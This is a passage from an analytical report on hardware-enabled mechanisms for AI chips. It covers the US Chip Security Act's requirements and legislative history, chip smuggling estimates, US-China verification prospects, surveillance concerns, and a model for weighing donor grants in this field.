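The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) called the on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that rushed security features could undermine trust in American chips. The association offered to work with Congress on other ways to prevent smuggling.

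The description "new" was only partly true, since Nvidia had announced its location software three months earlier. "Untested" was fairer, because nobody had published a test showing that such software could withstand an owner's attempts to deceive it. Whether "potentially infeasible" is accurate depends on what the law requires. It is much easier to verify which country a connected chip is in than to track every chip at all times.

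Foster gave a different account in a November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, described in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could carry out the bill's anti-smuggling measures, and he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story. Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, so he has an interest in making it look practical.

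His account is believable, because Reuters had already found independent experts who agreed that much of the necessary technology was in Nvidia's chips. But it leaves open what the representatives meant. Besides pings, the bill as drafted would accept site inspections or companies' own declarations, which any chipmaker could manage. A company whose chips can send pings may also still be unable to detect a stolen key. Nvidia's decision later that month to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence, because the company made it publicly and customers will have to comply with it.

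The two positions are also compatible. A mandate that Nvidia could meet easily might be difficult for a smaller association member whose chips have less security hardware. A grant for an open implementation would help the smaller company more than it would help Nvidia.

Chipmakers can also spend heavily to oppose rules. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his separate bill to give American customers priority for AI chips, The Business Times reports. That amount exceeds the total for the 2024 flexHEG funding round.

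### The limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has restricted how customers use its chips before. In February 2021, during a shortage of gaming cards, it released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a software limiter on mining Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency. The limiter detected the pattern of calculations used in mining and cut its speed by about half, while games ran normally. Nvidia said the driver (the program a computer uses to control the card), the card's firmware and the chip checked one another, so owners couldn't simply remove the limit.

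Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that lifted the limit on some machines. It added a revised limiter to later cards, but a mining program could recover about 70% of their full speed by August 2021 and all of it by May 2022. Hackers who broke into Nvidia in February 2022 demanded that the company remove the limiter. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia soon dropped the restriction.

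Longview Philanthropy cites Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining as an example of a rule that ordinary hardware security can enforce. The limiter is also a good precedent for adoption, because Nvidia designed it, put it into millions of cards and told buyers about it, though no law required it. Nvidia had a commercial reason, since it wanted gamers to be able to buy gaming cards and was selling separate cards to miners.

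The limiter is a discouraging precedent for security. A program defeated it completely after about 15 months, a quarter of the five years for which an AI chip might be useful. Miners could then download the program at almost no extra cost per card.

Not all of the limiter's weaknesses would carry over to an AI chip. The limiter relied partly on a driver running on the owner's computer, whereas an offline licence can work entirely inside the chip. But the accidentally released driver shows the risk of any mechanism that depends on the maker never signing the wrong software.

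### What can spread without the chipmaker

Outsiders can get some version of several mechanisms into use by themselves, though usually a weaker one.

| Mechanism | Without the chipmaker | What the chipmaker would add |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps, power sensors, memory wipes | Usable wherever the site operator agrees | Details of the chip that make checks more accurate |
| Location checks | The host CPU can sign the reply | A signature from the GPU itself |
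| GPU fingerprints | The program runs on ordinary rented GPUs | Registration of every chip before sale |
| Retrofitted enclosures | Can reveal tampering and erase their own keys | Fuses that disable the chip |
| FlexHEG | Some functions on a programmable network card | Direct access to the chip's data |
| Usage metering | Estimates from power and network traffic | Protected counters inside the chip |
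| Offline licensing | No secure version | Signed firmware or new circuits |

The equipment in the first row depends least on chipmakers, but somebody still has to persuade the data centre's owner to accept it. An enclosure also needs the owner's agreement, and a server company might refuse to repair a machine that an outsider has sealed. Secure licensing depends most on chipmakers, because Nvidia's GPUs won't enforce a licence until Nvidia decides they should.

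Google or Amazon could adopt a mechanism before Nvidia does. Both run many of their own chips in their own data centres, so either could add a guarantee processor to protect its customers' model weights and test it on its own machines before offering it to anyone else. This would do little against smuggling, since chips that stay with their designer are already hard to smuggle. But it could provide years of evidence about speed and false alarms, which Nvidia would want before changing its own chips.

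## Adoption by governments

Governments can require chipmakers to add mechanisms they wouldn't add voluntarily. One government might do this alone to enforce its export controls, or rival governments might do it together to verify each other's compliance with an agreement. The US Congress is close to requiring checks on exported chips, but no rival governments have yet agreed to install anything. An export official mainly needs to know whether an American chip has reached a forbidden country. Inspectors under an agreement might need to know what chips in both countries are computing, and both governments would have to trust the inspectors' equipment.

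### What the Chip Security Act requires

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, sponsors the Chip Security Act in the House. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, contains a full version of the act for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Negotiators had not released the final version by 4 December, but people familiar with the talks told Eastland that the changes were minimal.

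The amendment covers data-centre AI chips and computers that contain them. It leaves out CPUs, chips that mainly route network traffic, and anything not designed or marketed for data centres. Chips must have a mechanism when they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Chips in the United States are exempt. Chips already abroad also seem to be exempt while they stay with the same user, although Commerce could still check where they are and who owns them.

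Several methods count as a "chip security mechanism", and some involve no change to the chip:

- regular on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- regular statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- pings to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- any other method that Commerce believes can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country.

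The "attestations" in the amendment are company statements made by people, not generated by chips. To use this method, an American company must keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A large American cloud company could therefore vouch for its own foreign data centres without installing anything. This exception is reasonable because smugglers mostly work through resellers and shell companies.

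Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. Where it offers a choice between inspections and pings, pings may be cheaper. If 500 sites each needed two inspections a year at $20,000 a visit, inspections would cost $20 million a year. IAPS estimated that a basic ping scheme would cost under $1 million over several years.

The table shows the amendment's deadlines and when they would fall if the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026.

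| Deadline | Date | What Commerce must or may do |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Late July 2027 | Must report to Congress on suitable mechanisms |
| 270 days | Late September 2027 | Must publish proposed rules |
| One year | End of 2027 | Must issue final rules and start requiring mechanisms |
| Two years | End of 2028 | Must report on possible improvements, then again each year for three years |
| Two years after each assessment | End of 2030 for the first | May require the improvements on exported chips |

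The final rules may require companies to tell Commerce if a mechanism still can't confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. Commerce may also keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. A missing reply to a location ping means little without such a record, so the power to keep one may matter as much as the pings.

The studies due from the end of 2028 would cover much more than location. Commerce would have to examine how well different methods prevent tampering, how much they slow a chip and whether they introduce new weaknesses. It would also have to estimate the cost of defeating them at scale, which engineers working on secure enclosures still don't know. The amendment requires Commerce to support research where necessary but provides no money for it.

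Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and existing export powers had failed to deal with a large supply of untracked foreign chips. The mandate could therefore weaken if Huawei's output grew enough.

### From the first bill to the defence package

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Eight House members introduced their version on 15 May (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore such features, Transformer reported.

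A later draft from July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), accepted audits and company certifications as well as pings. An August draft for the previous year's defence bill, also published by the House Rules Committee (2025), extended the deadline to a year. These changes made the bill easier to comply with but removed its guarantee of demand for chip engineering.

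The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry feedback.

By July, senators planned to include it in a package of changes to their defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item reposted by Sen. Jim Banks' office. The package also contained the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the Match Act, which would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment.

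The Senate's defence bill then stalled. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July and that the House passed its own defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a Senate committee's text.

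According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the New York Times reported in October that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed to be a Chinese intelligence asset close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Beijing rejects the claim. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, is accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Huang resigned in November and returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board, which strengthened support in both parties for adding the chip bills to the defence package.

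On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed to attach all three bills, Eastland reported the next day. Eastland describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the bill still seems to allow a choice of methods. As of 4 December, Congress had neither published the final text nor voted on it.

The Chip Security Act will probably become law as part of the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for the past half century. The White House may be an obstacle. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported that officials there were helping to shape the chip bills without endorsing them. If the defence bill fails, the chip provisions could return under Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, who supports them and is due to become Speaker on 3 January.

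### How much smuggling there is

Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled, which would be worth roughly $10 billion to $54 billion at the H100's launch price. Documented cases add up to less because some shipments go unnoticed. A Financial Times investigation, cited by Transformer, found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in three months. At that rate, smugglers would have moved about $13 billion worth between October 2022 and the end of 2025, which is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

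In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals worth over $100 million each, according to the news report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. He conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to the Business Times opinion article *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

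The researcher Erich Grunewald told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 at once. Location checks should be much better at exposing the large ones. An investigator will notice if 10,000 chips at one site stop replying, but five missing chips look like ordinary repairs. Tips from insiders could help expose the small ones. Rounds's own bill, which has passed the Senate, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information.

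Foreign governments would also have to help, since American inspectors can't freely enter a warehouse in Malaysia. In November, the United States and nine partners, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to the broadcaster VOA (2026). Malaysia and Thailand, which smugglers have allegedly used as routes to China, did not sign.

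Licensed sales could matter more than smuggling. Lau and colleagues report that the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026. If each chip is roughly equal to an H100, that is about a third more than Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled by the end of 2025. None of these chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. But a location check can only enforce a government's chosen policy, so it would be worth much less if a later administration let such sales go ahead.

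### The developers' request and the US-China talks

Leading figures at all the major AI developers made the July 2026 request for tools to pace AI development, according to Amodo, which builds such tools. Pacing means controlling how fast the most capable systems advance. The request is good evidence that people inside the industry see a need, since their own companies would have to accept the inspections. But it asked the government to support developing the tools, which is a much smaller step than agreeing to install them.

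Other groups wanted the United States and China to act immediately. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, argued that work on controlling AI needs time more than it needs chips, energy or money, and urged the two governments to start creating that time at their September meeting.

The official talks have been more modest. They began with the May 2026 summit in Beijing, after which China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result but the United States issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, the White House confirmed a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It didn't define an incident, Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. VOA reported that the channel was still not working by mid-November.

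Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting also promised more cooperation on AI, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported.

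None of these commitments needs a hardware-enabled mechanism. A usage meter can't show whether an officer approved a military decision. An incident channel needs people to answer messages, though it could later be used to ask about a broken seal before anyone makes an accusation.

Plans to share ways of testing advanced AI systems, which VOA also mentions, are more promising. If the two countries eventually agreed that certain models must pass certain tests, each would want to know that the other was running the model it had tested. Recomputation could be used to check this without changing the chips.

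The US government seems reluctant to go further. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An agreement to limit training would probably require the government to change that position.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), proposes that Washington and Beijing lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs. Because the members wouldn't trust one another, the agreement would involve extensive verification, including tracking AI chips. It would create strong demand for hardware-enabled mechanisms, but no government has adopted it.

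Researchers have gone further than officials in discussing verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint US-Chinese paper, appeared on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting. It examines how to turn broad goals into specific claims that another country can check. It also discusses verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and considers how the two countries could conduct research both would trust. Hardware-enabled mechanisms probably belong mainly under infrastructure, though a signed compute total is also a kind of proof.

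The mechanisms in the paper vary in maturity, and the paper calls for more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. It shows that researchers from both countries can work on the subject together, which a joint engineering project would require, but it doesn't commit either government.

### Why China might distrust American mechanisms

When China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged back doors in its H20 chips, the company was able to deny that the chips tracked their location. The Chip Security Act would make a similar denial harder for future chips because it could require software that reports their location. Read literally, Huizenga's amendment would apply even to chips that Commerce approved for sale to China.

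Chinese officials could distrust Nvidia's chips even if they thought the company was honest, because Nvidia must obey American law and holds the key that signs its firmware. A future American government might order the company to send out an update that collects more data or slows the chips down. American officials would have the same reason to distrust a mechanism that Huawei designed and could update.

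Location data is also sensitive, because a list of sites with large numbers of AI chips would help an intelligence agency and might help a military planner choose targets. Huizenga's amendment does little to ease that concern, since the same section requires a Pentagon report on how China's rocket force uses AI and exploits access to American chips.

In the United States, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes a related argument that compulsory location features could create weaknesses in the systems that allied countries run on American chips. This objection, like Nvidia's similar one, applies much more strongly to remote shutdown than to signed pings.

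Beijing also objects to the purpose of the bills. It has repeatedly denounced all three as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons, according to The Korea Times. In November, its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over separate American chip restrictions, The Straits Times reports. Chinese officials may find it hard to accept a mechanism as neutral treaty equipment if the United States first introduced it to keep chips out of China.

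### What an open design can and can't answer

Publishing the design of a guarantee processor or a network tap would let Chinese engineers search it for back doors. They could simulate it, attack it and suggest changes before anyone manufactured it. Publication may also make cooperation legally easier, because US export rules generally don't restrict information that is freely available to the public.

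The engineers would still have to check that the finished device matched the published design. One way is to let China choose devices at random after delivery and take them apart. If 1% of the devices had a hidden change, and examining a device always revealed it, 300 random examinations would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device. If each examination had only a 50% chance of spotting the change, that would fall to about 78%. Tiny changes to a chip's circuits are hard to see, so a simple chip with relatively large circuits would be easier to check than a modern GPU.

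Alternatively, each country could build its own device to the same specification, with both installed at every site. Inspectors would accept a result only if the two devices agreed. This avoids relying on one manufacturer, but each country would worry that the other's device was secretly sending out data. To prevent this, the site's owner would have to control every cable leaving the devices and let out only a short, readable answer.

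Publishing the guarantee processor's design would not reveal the design of the GPU beside it. Chinese engineers could confirm that the guarantee processor had no shutdown command, but they could not check Nvidia's firmware for one. Network taps and power sensors avoid much of this problem because they work from outside the GPU and don't need Nvidia's keys. They look like a better starting point for a joint project than firmware inside an American GPU.

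Openness also can't remove objections to a device's purpose. Chinese engineers can use a published design to confirm that a device reports a chip's location to Washington, and their government may still refuse it. The two governments would need to negotiate what the device measures, who receives the results and who can approve updates. Petrie and Aarne's rule that several parties must sign each update would help, provided that neither country could reach the required number of signatures with only its allies.

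### How a location mandate could help or bypass other mechanisms

A mandate could provide some of what the more ambitious mechanisms need. If companies complied by using signed pings, far more chips would have regular contact with a verifier and working identity keys, which signed usage totals and offline licences also need. Engineers would also learn how often chips fail to reply when their owners are complying, and how other owners try to cheat.

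The Commerce Department's record of chips abroad might be even more useful, because it would narrow the search for hidden stockpiles that could undermine an agreement on AI training. But it would omit Chinese chips and the many American chips that stay in the United States.

The law might do nothing to advance these mechanisms if companies complied through inspections and signed declarations. Its basic requirement is also limited to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect, which favours existing tools such as Nvidia's software over techniques still in the laboratory. The table compares what Huizenga's amendment would mean for each mechanism.

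| Mechanism | Likely effect of the amendment |
|---|---|
| Signed location checks | Count towards compliance, but companies may be able to use other methods |
| Tamper protection | Commerce must study it and may later require it on exported chips |
| Usage metering | Not needed to show where a chip is; later studies could cover it |
| Offline licensing | The amendment does not direct Commerce to require anything that limits a chip's function |
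| FlexHEG | No early demand, since location checks need not involve new hardware |
| Network taps and power sensors | No direct demand, because they check how chips are used |

An earlier draft named two stronger measures, slowing chips and collecting data from them, but postponed both until after a feasibility study, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by the American think tank CSIS. The June 2026 amendment names neither, but it lets Commerce study any method it considers suitable for preventing unauthorised use, which is broad enough to include licences. But it also says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, so chipmakers would have a strong argument against a licence that stopped a chip.

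The dates suit some mechanisms better than others. If the first study finished at the end of 2028, Commerce would have until the end of 2030 to require improvements. That might be long enough for better firmware or an enclosure added to a server. The first chips based on Ammann and Dalrymple's proposed flexHEG programme would come too late, because they could go on sale in 2032 at the earliest. The last annual study, due at the end of 2031, could lead to requirements as late as the end of 2033, which would leave time for new silicon.

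A location law may also make later laws harder to pass. Chipmakers could argue that Congress has already dealt with smuggling and should wait for the results before adding anything stricter. This could hinder the bill on licence checks that Bill Foster plans for 2027. The Chip Security Act took up only tracking, the other half of the plans he described to Reuters in 2025. His party will control both chambers in 2027, but a bill that allows chips to be disabled will face much stronger objections than one that lets companies comply with an annual inventory.

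## Whether the next grant does more here than elsewhere

A mechanism does little good if it arrives too late, if nobody adopts it, or if a smuggler can defeat it. The return on a grant can be written roughly as a product:

*R = r × a × w × V*

where *r* is how much the grant raises the chance that the mechanism is ready in time, *a* the chance that companies or governments adopt it once it is ready, *w* the chance that it then works against a covert adversary, and *V* the value if it does.

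Suppose a grant raises the chance of readiness by 10 percentage points, adoption has a 20% chance and the mechanism has a 50% chance of working. The grant then raises the chance of obtaining *V* by 1 percentage point (10% × 20% × 50%).

If a mandate raised the chance of adoption to 50% and nothing else changed, the return would rise to 2.5%. But chipmakers would then do most of the work themselves. If the grant added only 3 points to the chance of readiness, the return would be 3% × 50% × 50% = 0.75%. A mandate can therefore make a mechanism much more likely to be adopted while making a grant for it slightly less useful.

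All these numbers are illustrative. The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others as they were in the first example. The ranges for the inputs are also guesses.

| Input | Range | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the chance of readiness | 1% to 20% | 0.1% to 2% |
| Chance of adoption | 5% to 50% | 0.25% to 2.5% |
| Chance of working | 30% to 70% | 0.6% to 1.4% |

The answer depends heavily on readiness and adoption, because a donor knows least about them. Value could matter even more, because making a treaty on AI training possible is probably worth far more than stopping some smuggling. A treaty mechanism with a 0.2% return could therefore be a better grant than a location check with a 1% return.

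The comparison also depends on cost. A $30 million grant with a 1% chance of success costs $3 billion per expected success, while a $3 million test programme with a 0.2% chance costs $1.5 billion.

Published probabilities of adoption are rare. Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives about a 25% chance of a European Union requirement before 2029 and a 15% chance of a US-Chinese treaty involving HEMs by 2030, and says these figures rest largely on intuition. It also takes a 19% chance of any such treaty from the forecasting site Metaculus and raises it to about 30% if tamper-evident hardware is available by 2029. If readiness makes a treaty more likely, a fixed value of *a* understates the return. But a frightening AI incident could also speed up both the engineering and the diplomacy, in which case less of the increase would be due to the hardware.

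### Work that no company will pay for

Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they paid. Treaty verification is one, since a chipmaker couldn't charge everyone the treaty protected. In their essay for IFP, Ammann and Dalrymple argue that no company in the industry has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives. They cite ransomware as evidence that markets supply too little security.

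*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) makes a similar case for federal money. Companies fix faults that drive customers away, such as a chatbot's bad answers. But protection against foreign governments can take years of research, and companies may fail to coordinate on it unless a buyer clearly wants it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific reason for the gap. In ordinary computer security, the defender can usually trust somebody, such as the chip's designer, the cloud company or the user. A government that wanted to break a treaty could order all of them to help it cheat. Many of the security experts interviewed for the paper said this differed from the threats they usually consider. Most of the research problems the paper lists had received little or no work by early 2025.

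This is a good argument for funding treaty verification, but a poor one for funding location checks on Nvidia's newest chips, because Nvidia's own software already covers those. It also doesn't establish who should pay. Governments normally fund public goods, so a donor's best reason to fund this work is that governments may start too late.

### Readiness before a crisis

Option value is the value of being able to do something later without committing to it now. Governments that show no interest in verification today might want it urgently after a disaster. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which even rivals cooperated quickly. IFP makes the same case for preparing now and warns that without better verification, "pacing" AI development could in practice mean pausing it.

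The 20% chance of adoption in the example could be an average of two very different futures. Suppose a crisis has a 25% chance of happening, and governments would have a 50% chance of adopting the mechanism in a crisis and a 10% chance without one. The average is then 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%.

Multiplying average adoption by average value understates the mechanism's expected value, because governments are most likely to adopt it when it is most valuable. If it is worth 1 in calm times and 10 in a crisis, multiplying the averages gives 0.20 × 3.25 = 0.65. Calculating the two futures separately and adding them gives 0.125 × 10 + 0.075 × 1 = 1.325, about twice as much.

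The option loses value if nobody maintains it, because a prototype built around H200 servers will need new work for each later generation of chips. A crisis would bring plenty of government money but no extra time, so donors should favour work that takes a long time whatever the budget, such as recording how often seals break by accident or letting foreign engineers study a design until they trust it.

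### The precedent of Project Vela

IFP and Amodo both present Project Vela as a model. The US Defense Department began it in September 1959 to improve the detection of foreign nuclear explosions. Sandia Lab News (2023) reports that it covered explosions in space, at ground level and underground, and that engineers worked on the satellites while diplomats were still negotiating a test ban.

The diplomats needed better evidence. When experts met in Geneva in 1958 to design a monitoring system, they had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). Two American physicists calculated that worldwide monitoring would need about 650 seismic stations. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts, and the conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170. Doubts about monitoring then helped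 keep underground tests out of the 1963 test ban treaty.

Those doubts turned out to be exaggerated. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the planned network. Yet governments didn't agree on the text of a full ban until 1996. In the three decades after the early talks failed, they carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

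Vela therefore supports part of the case for funding. Better measurements in 1958 might have removed an obstacle to a full ban, and *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification* credits the Defense Department's work under Vela and its successors with providing the technical basis for all US test-ban negotiations. But the long wait after the late 1960s shows that *a* can stay low even when the technology is good enough.

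The comparison with Vela also makes hardware-enabled mechanisms look better than they should. Seismometers outside the Soviet Union could pick up Soviet explosions, so the American military benefited from Vela with or without a treaty. By contrast, a guarantee processor or network tap produces nothing until the other government lets someone install it.

Vela was much larger too. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts spending on seismology alone at $202 million before 1970, or roughly $2 billion at today's prices, nearly 70 times the $30 million that Ammann and Dalrymple propose. Donors could pay to start a similar program, but only governments could pay for one of Vela's size.

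### Whether the engineering can keep up with AI

Forecasting AI Futures estimates that tamper-proof mechanisms could be in wide use within 6 to 12 years of early 2026, given substantial funding and help from chipmakers. It estimates that retrofitted hardware that shows tampering, combined with inspections, could arrive sooner, between about 2029 and 2033. It also reports that flexHEG progress had stalled, with no active projects.

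AI companies have shorter schedules. IFP cites OpenAI's aim to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028, and a simple forecast by the research organisation METR in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Secure chips that become widespread in 2035 could be too late to inform the decisions they were meant for.

In the model, the risk of delay reduces *r*. If a grant raises the chance of technical success by 20 percentage points but there is a 50% chance that the result comes too late, *r* is 10%. A donor can reduce the risk of delay by funding firmware, seals and equipment outside the chip instead of new silicon.

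Mechanisms that arrive late may still have some use. If governments closed data centres in a crisis in 2029, equipment that arrived in 2032 could help to reopen them. That assumes such a crude measure would hold for three years, which is far from certain.

### Other funders and changing politics

A grant achieves less if a company or government would have paid for the same work. The mandate example already accounts for this. If there is a 70% chance that somebody else would have done the work in time, a grant that seems to add 10 percentage points to the chance of readiness adds only 3.

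The US government is the largest potential alternative to donor funding. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests giving Nvidia a defence contract to design verification mechanisms, which officials could order the company to prioritise under the Defense Production Act. Such a contract would bring far more money and better chip designers than any donor could.

Government and company funding would not replace everything a donor could support, since China would hardly trust a mechanism that Nvidia had designed for the Pentagon. Grants probably displace the least funding when they support open designs or independent attacks on commercial products. A grant can also draw in other money, because officials find it easier to fund a second prototype once they have seen the first one work. If the government would have started two years later anyway, the donor has brought the work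 forward by two years, which could be worth a great deal or almost nothing.

Politics can change the chance of adoption faster than engineers can build anything. According to Eastland, lobbying led by Nvidia and backed by the White House got an earlier chip bill removed from the annual defence package in 2025. A year later, three chip bills survived the same stage, after a scandal that led Nvidia's chief executive to briefly resign. No engineering result explains the difference. A three-year programme could begin when adoption looks likely and end when it looks unlikely, or the reverse.

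Donors can reduce this risk by choosing work with more than one use. A good enclosure could protect an AI developer's model weights even if no treaty required it. A licence scheme has fewer uses without political support, because few owners would choose to limit their own chips.

### Surveillance, concentrated power and new weaknesses

Kellerman argues in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that letting American authorities track chips and disable them remotely would transfer enormous power to one country. He compares the chips to the F-35 fighter, which has no kill switch but depends on American maintenance and software updates. European buyers would have few alternatives. The EU wants 20% of the world's chip manufacturing by 2030 and is on course for 11.7%.

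This objection, like Nvidia's, applies mainly to remote shutdown. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement, as Petrie proposes for off-switches. They would also limit verification to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which would leave out small firms and private individuals.

Defenders also argue that the alternatives could be worse. CNAS (2024) warns that without export controls, preventing the malicious use of advanced AI could require intrusive surveillance. This is a fair reply only if governments would choose surveillance over doing nothing. Critics charged that Plan A's proposal to account for all AI chips amounts to a surveillance state, which Astral Codex Ten rejects. Most people will never own such a chip, so a register of owners would reveal little about them. However, some of the proposed checks on inference handle records of what people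 ask a model to do, which would reveal much more.

Longview Philanthropy, which ran the 2025 call for HEMs, has since offered grants through its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026 and covers AI-enabled mass surveillance and the oversight of AI in government. A badly governed HEM could worsen surveillance and weaken oversight. The two programmes would complement each other well if the second paid people to write the limits on who may update, read or switch off the devices that the first helps to build.

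Harm can go into the model as a subtraction:

*R = r × a × (w × V − h × H)*

where *h* is the chance that an adopted mechanism causes serious harm and *H* the size of that harm. With *h* at 10% and *H* twice as large as *V*, the first example falls from 1% of *V* to 10% × 20% × (50% − 20%) = 0.6%.

The harm can occur even if the mechanism fails against a covert adversary. A device that a national laboratory can defeat may still let a government control an ordinary company that can't defeat it. A weak mechanism can therefore be worse than none, as can one that gives hackers a new way into thousands of servers. Adversarial testing can both raise *w* and lower *h*.

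### Other uses of the same money

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of HEM research with other uses of a donor's money. Ansari's four priorities for near-term research are on-chip metering, proof of how a developer trained a model, flexHEG certificates and licences built into hardware. These priorities help a donor who has already chosen the field. Longview's 2025 call set out criteria for choosing among HEM projects but didn't compare them with anything else.

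Better export rules may achieve more than chip engineering, for less money. IFP estimates that American and allied firms produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that the United States has access to only about ten times as much as China does. It attributes the gap to approved sales, smuggling, cloud services and lax control of foreign chip factories. Of these, location checks help mainly with smuggling.

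Commerce's November rule on cloud access needed no new hardware. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence for chips going to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s. Donors can't write such rules, but they can pay people to study and propose them. At $300,000 a year each, $30 million would employ ten analysts for ten years.

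Policy work fits the same model, but it raises the chance of adoption instead of readiness. Suppose a mechanism has a 40% chance of being ready in time anyway and a 50% chance of working, and a policy grant adds 5 points to the chance of adoption. The return is 40% × 5% × 50% = 1%, the same as in the first engineering example. If the chance of readiness were only 10%, the policy grant would return 0.25%. Each kind of work is worth more when the other is going well, so a donor should look for whichever is further behind.

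Inspections are available sooner. $30 million would pay for 1,500 inspections at $20,000 each, but only a government or a treaty body can obtain the right to enter a foreign site. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. However, everyone who knows about a violation may be loyal to the government committing it. For an agreement signed next year, both methods would still be a better investment than a new chip.

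A funder could also spend the next grant on protecting model weights. IFP cites a RAND estimate that a proof-of-concept data centre secure enough to hold valuable models would cost $37 million to $50 million, close to the cost of a large HEM prototype programme. AI developers have their own reasons to want such a data centre.

Technical safety research is the hardest to compare, because it changes the AI systems themselves. It can help without any treaty, as long as developers use the results. HEMs also depend on it, because verification is useful only if obeying the rule makes AI safer, as Baker and colleagues point out. Even a flawless certificate that a model passed a test does little good if the test is bad.

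The best argument for HEMs in this comparison is that the field is small. An extra $30 million would be about 2% of the $1.6 billion that *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* estimates for giving to AI safety non-profits in 2026, but seven times the 2024 flexHEG round. The first few million dollars can therefore still pay for basic measurements that nobody has made. This advantage shrinks as the programme grows, and a field can be small because earlier funders looked at it and chose something else.

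### Paying in stages

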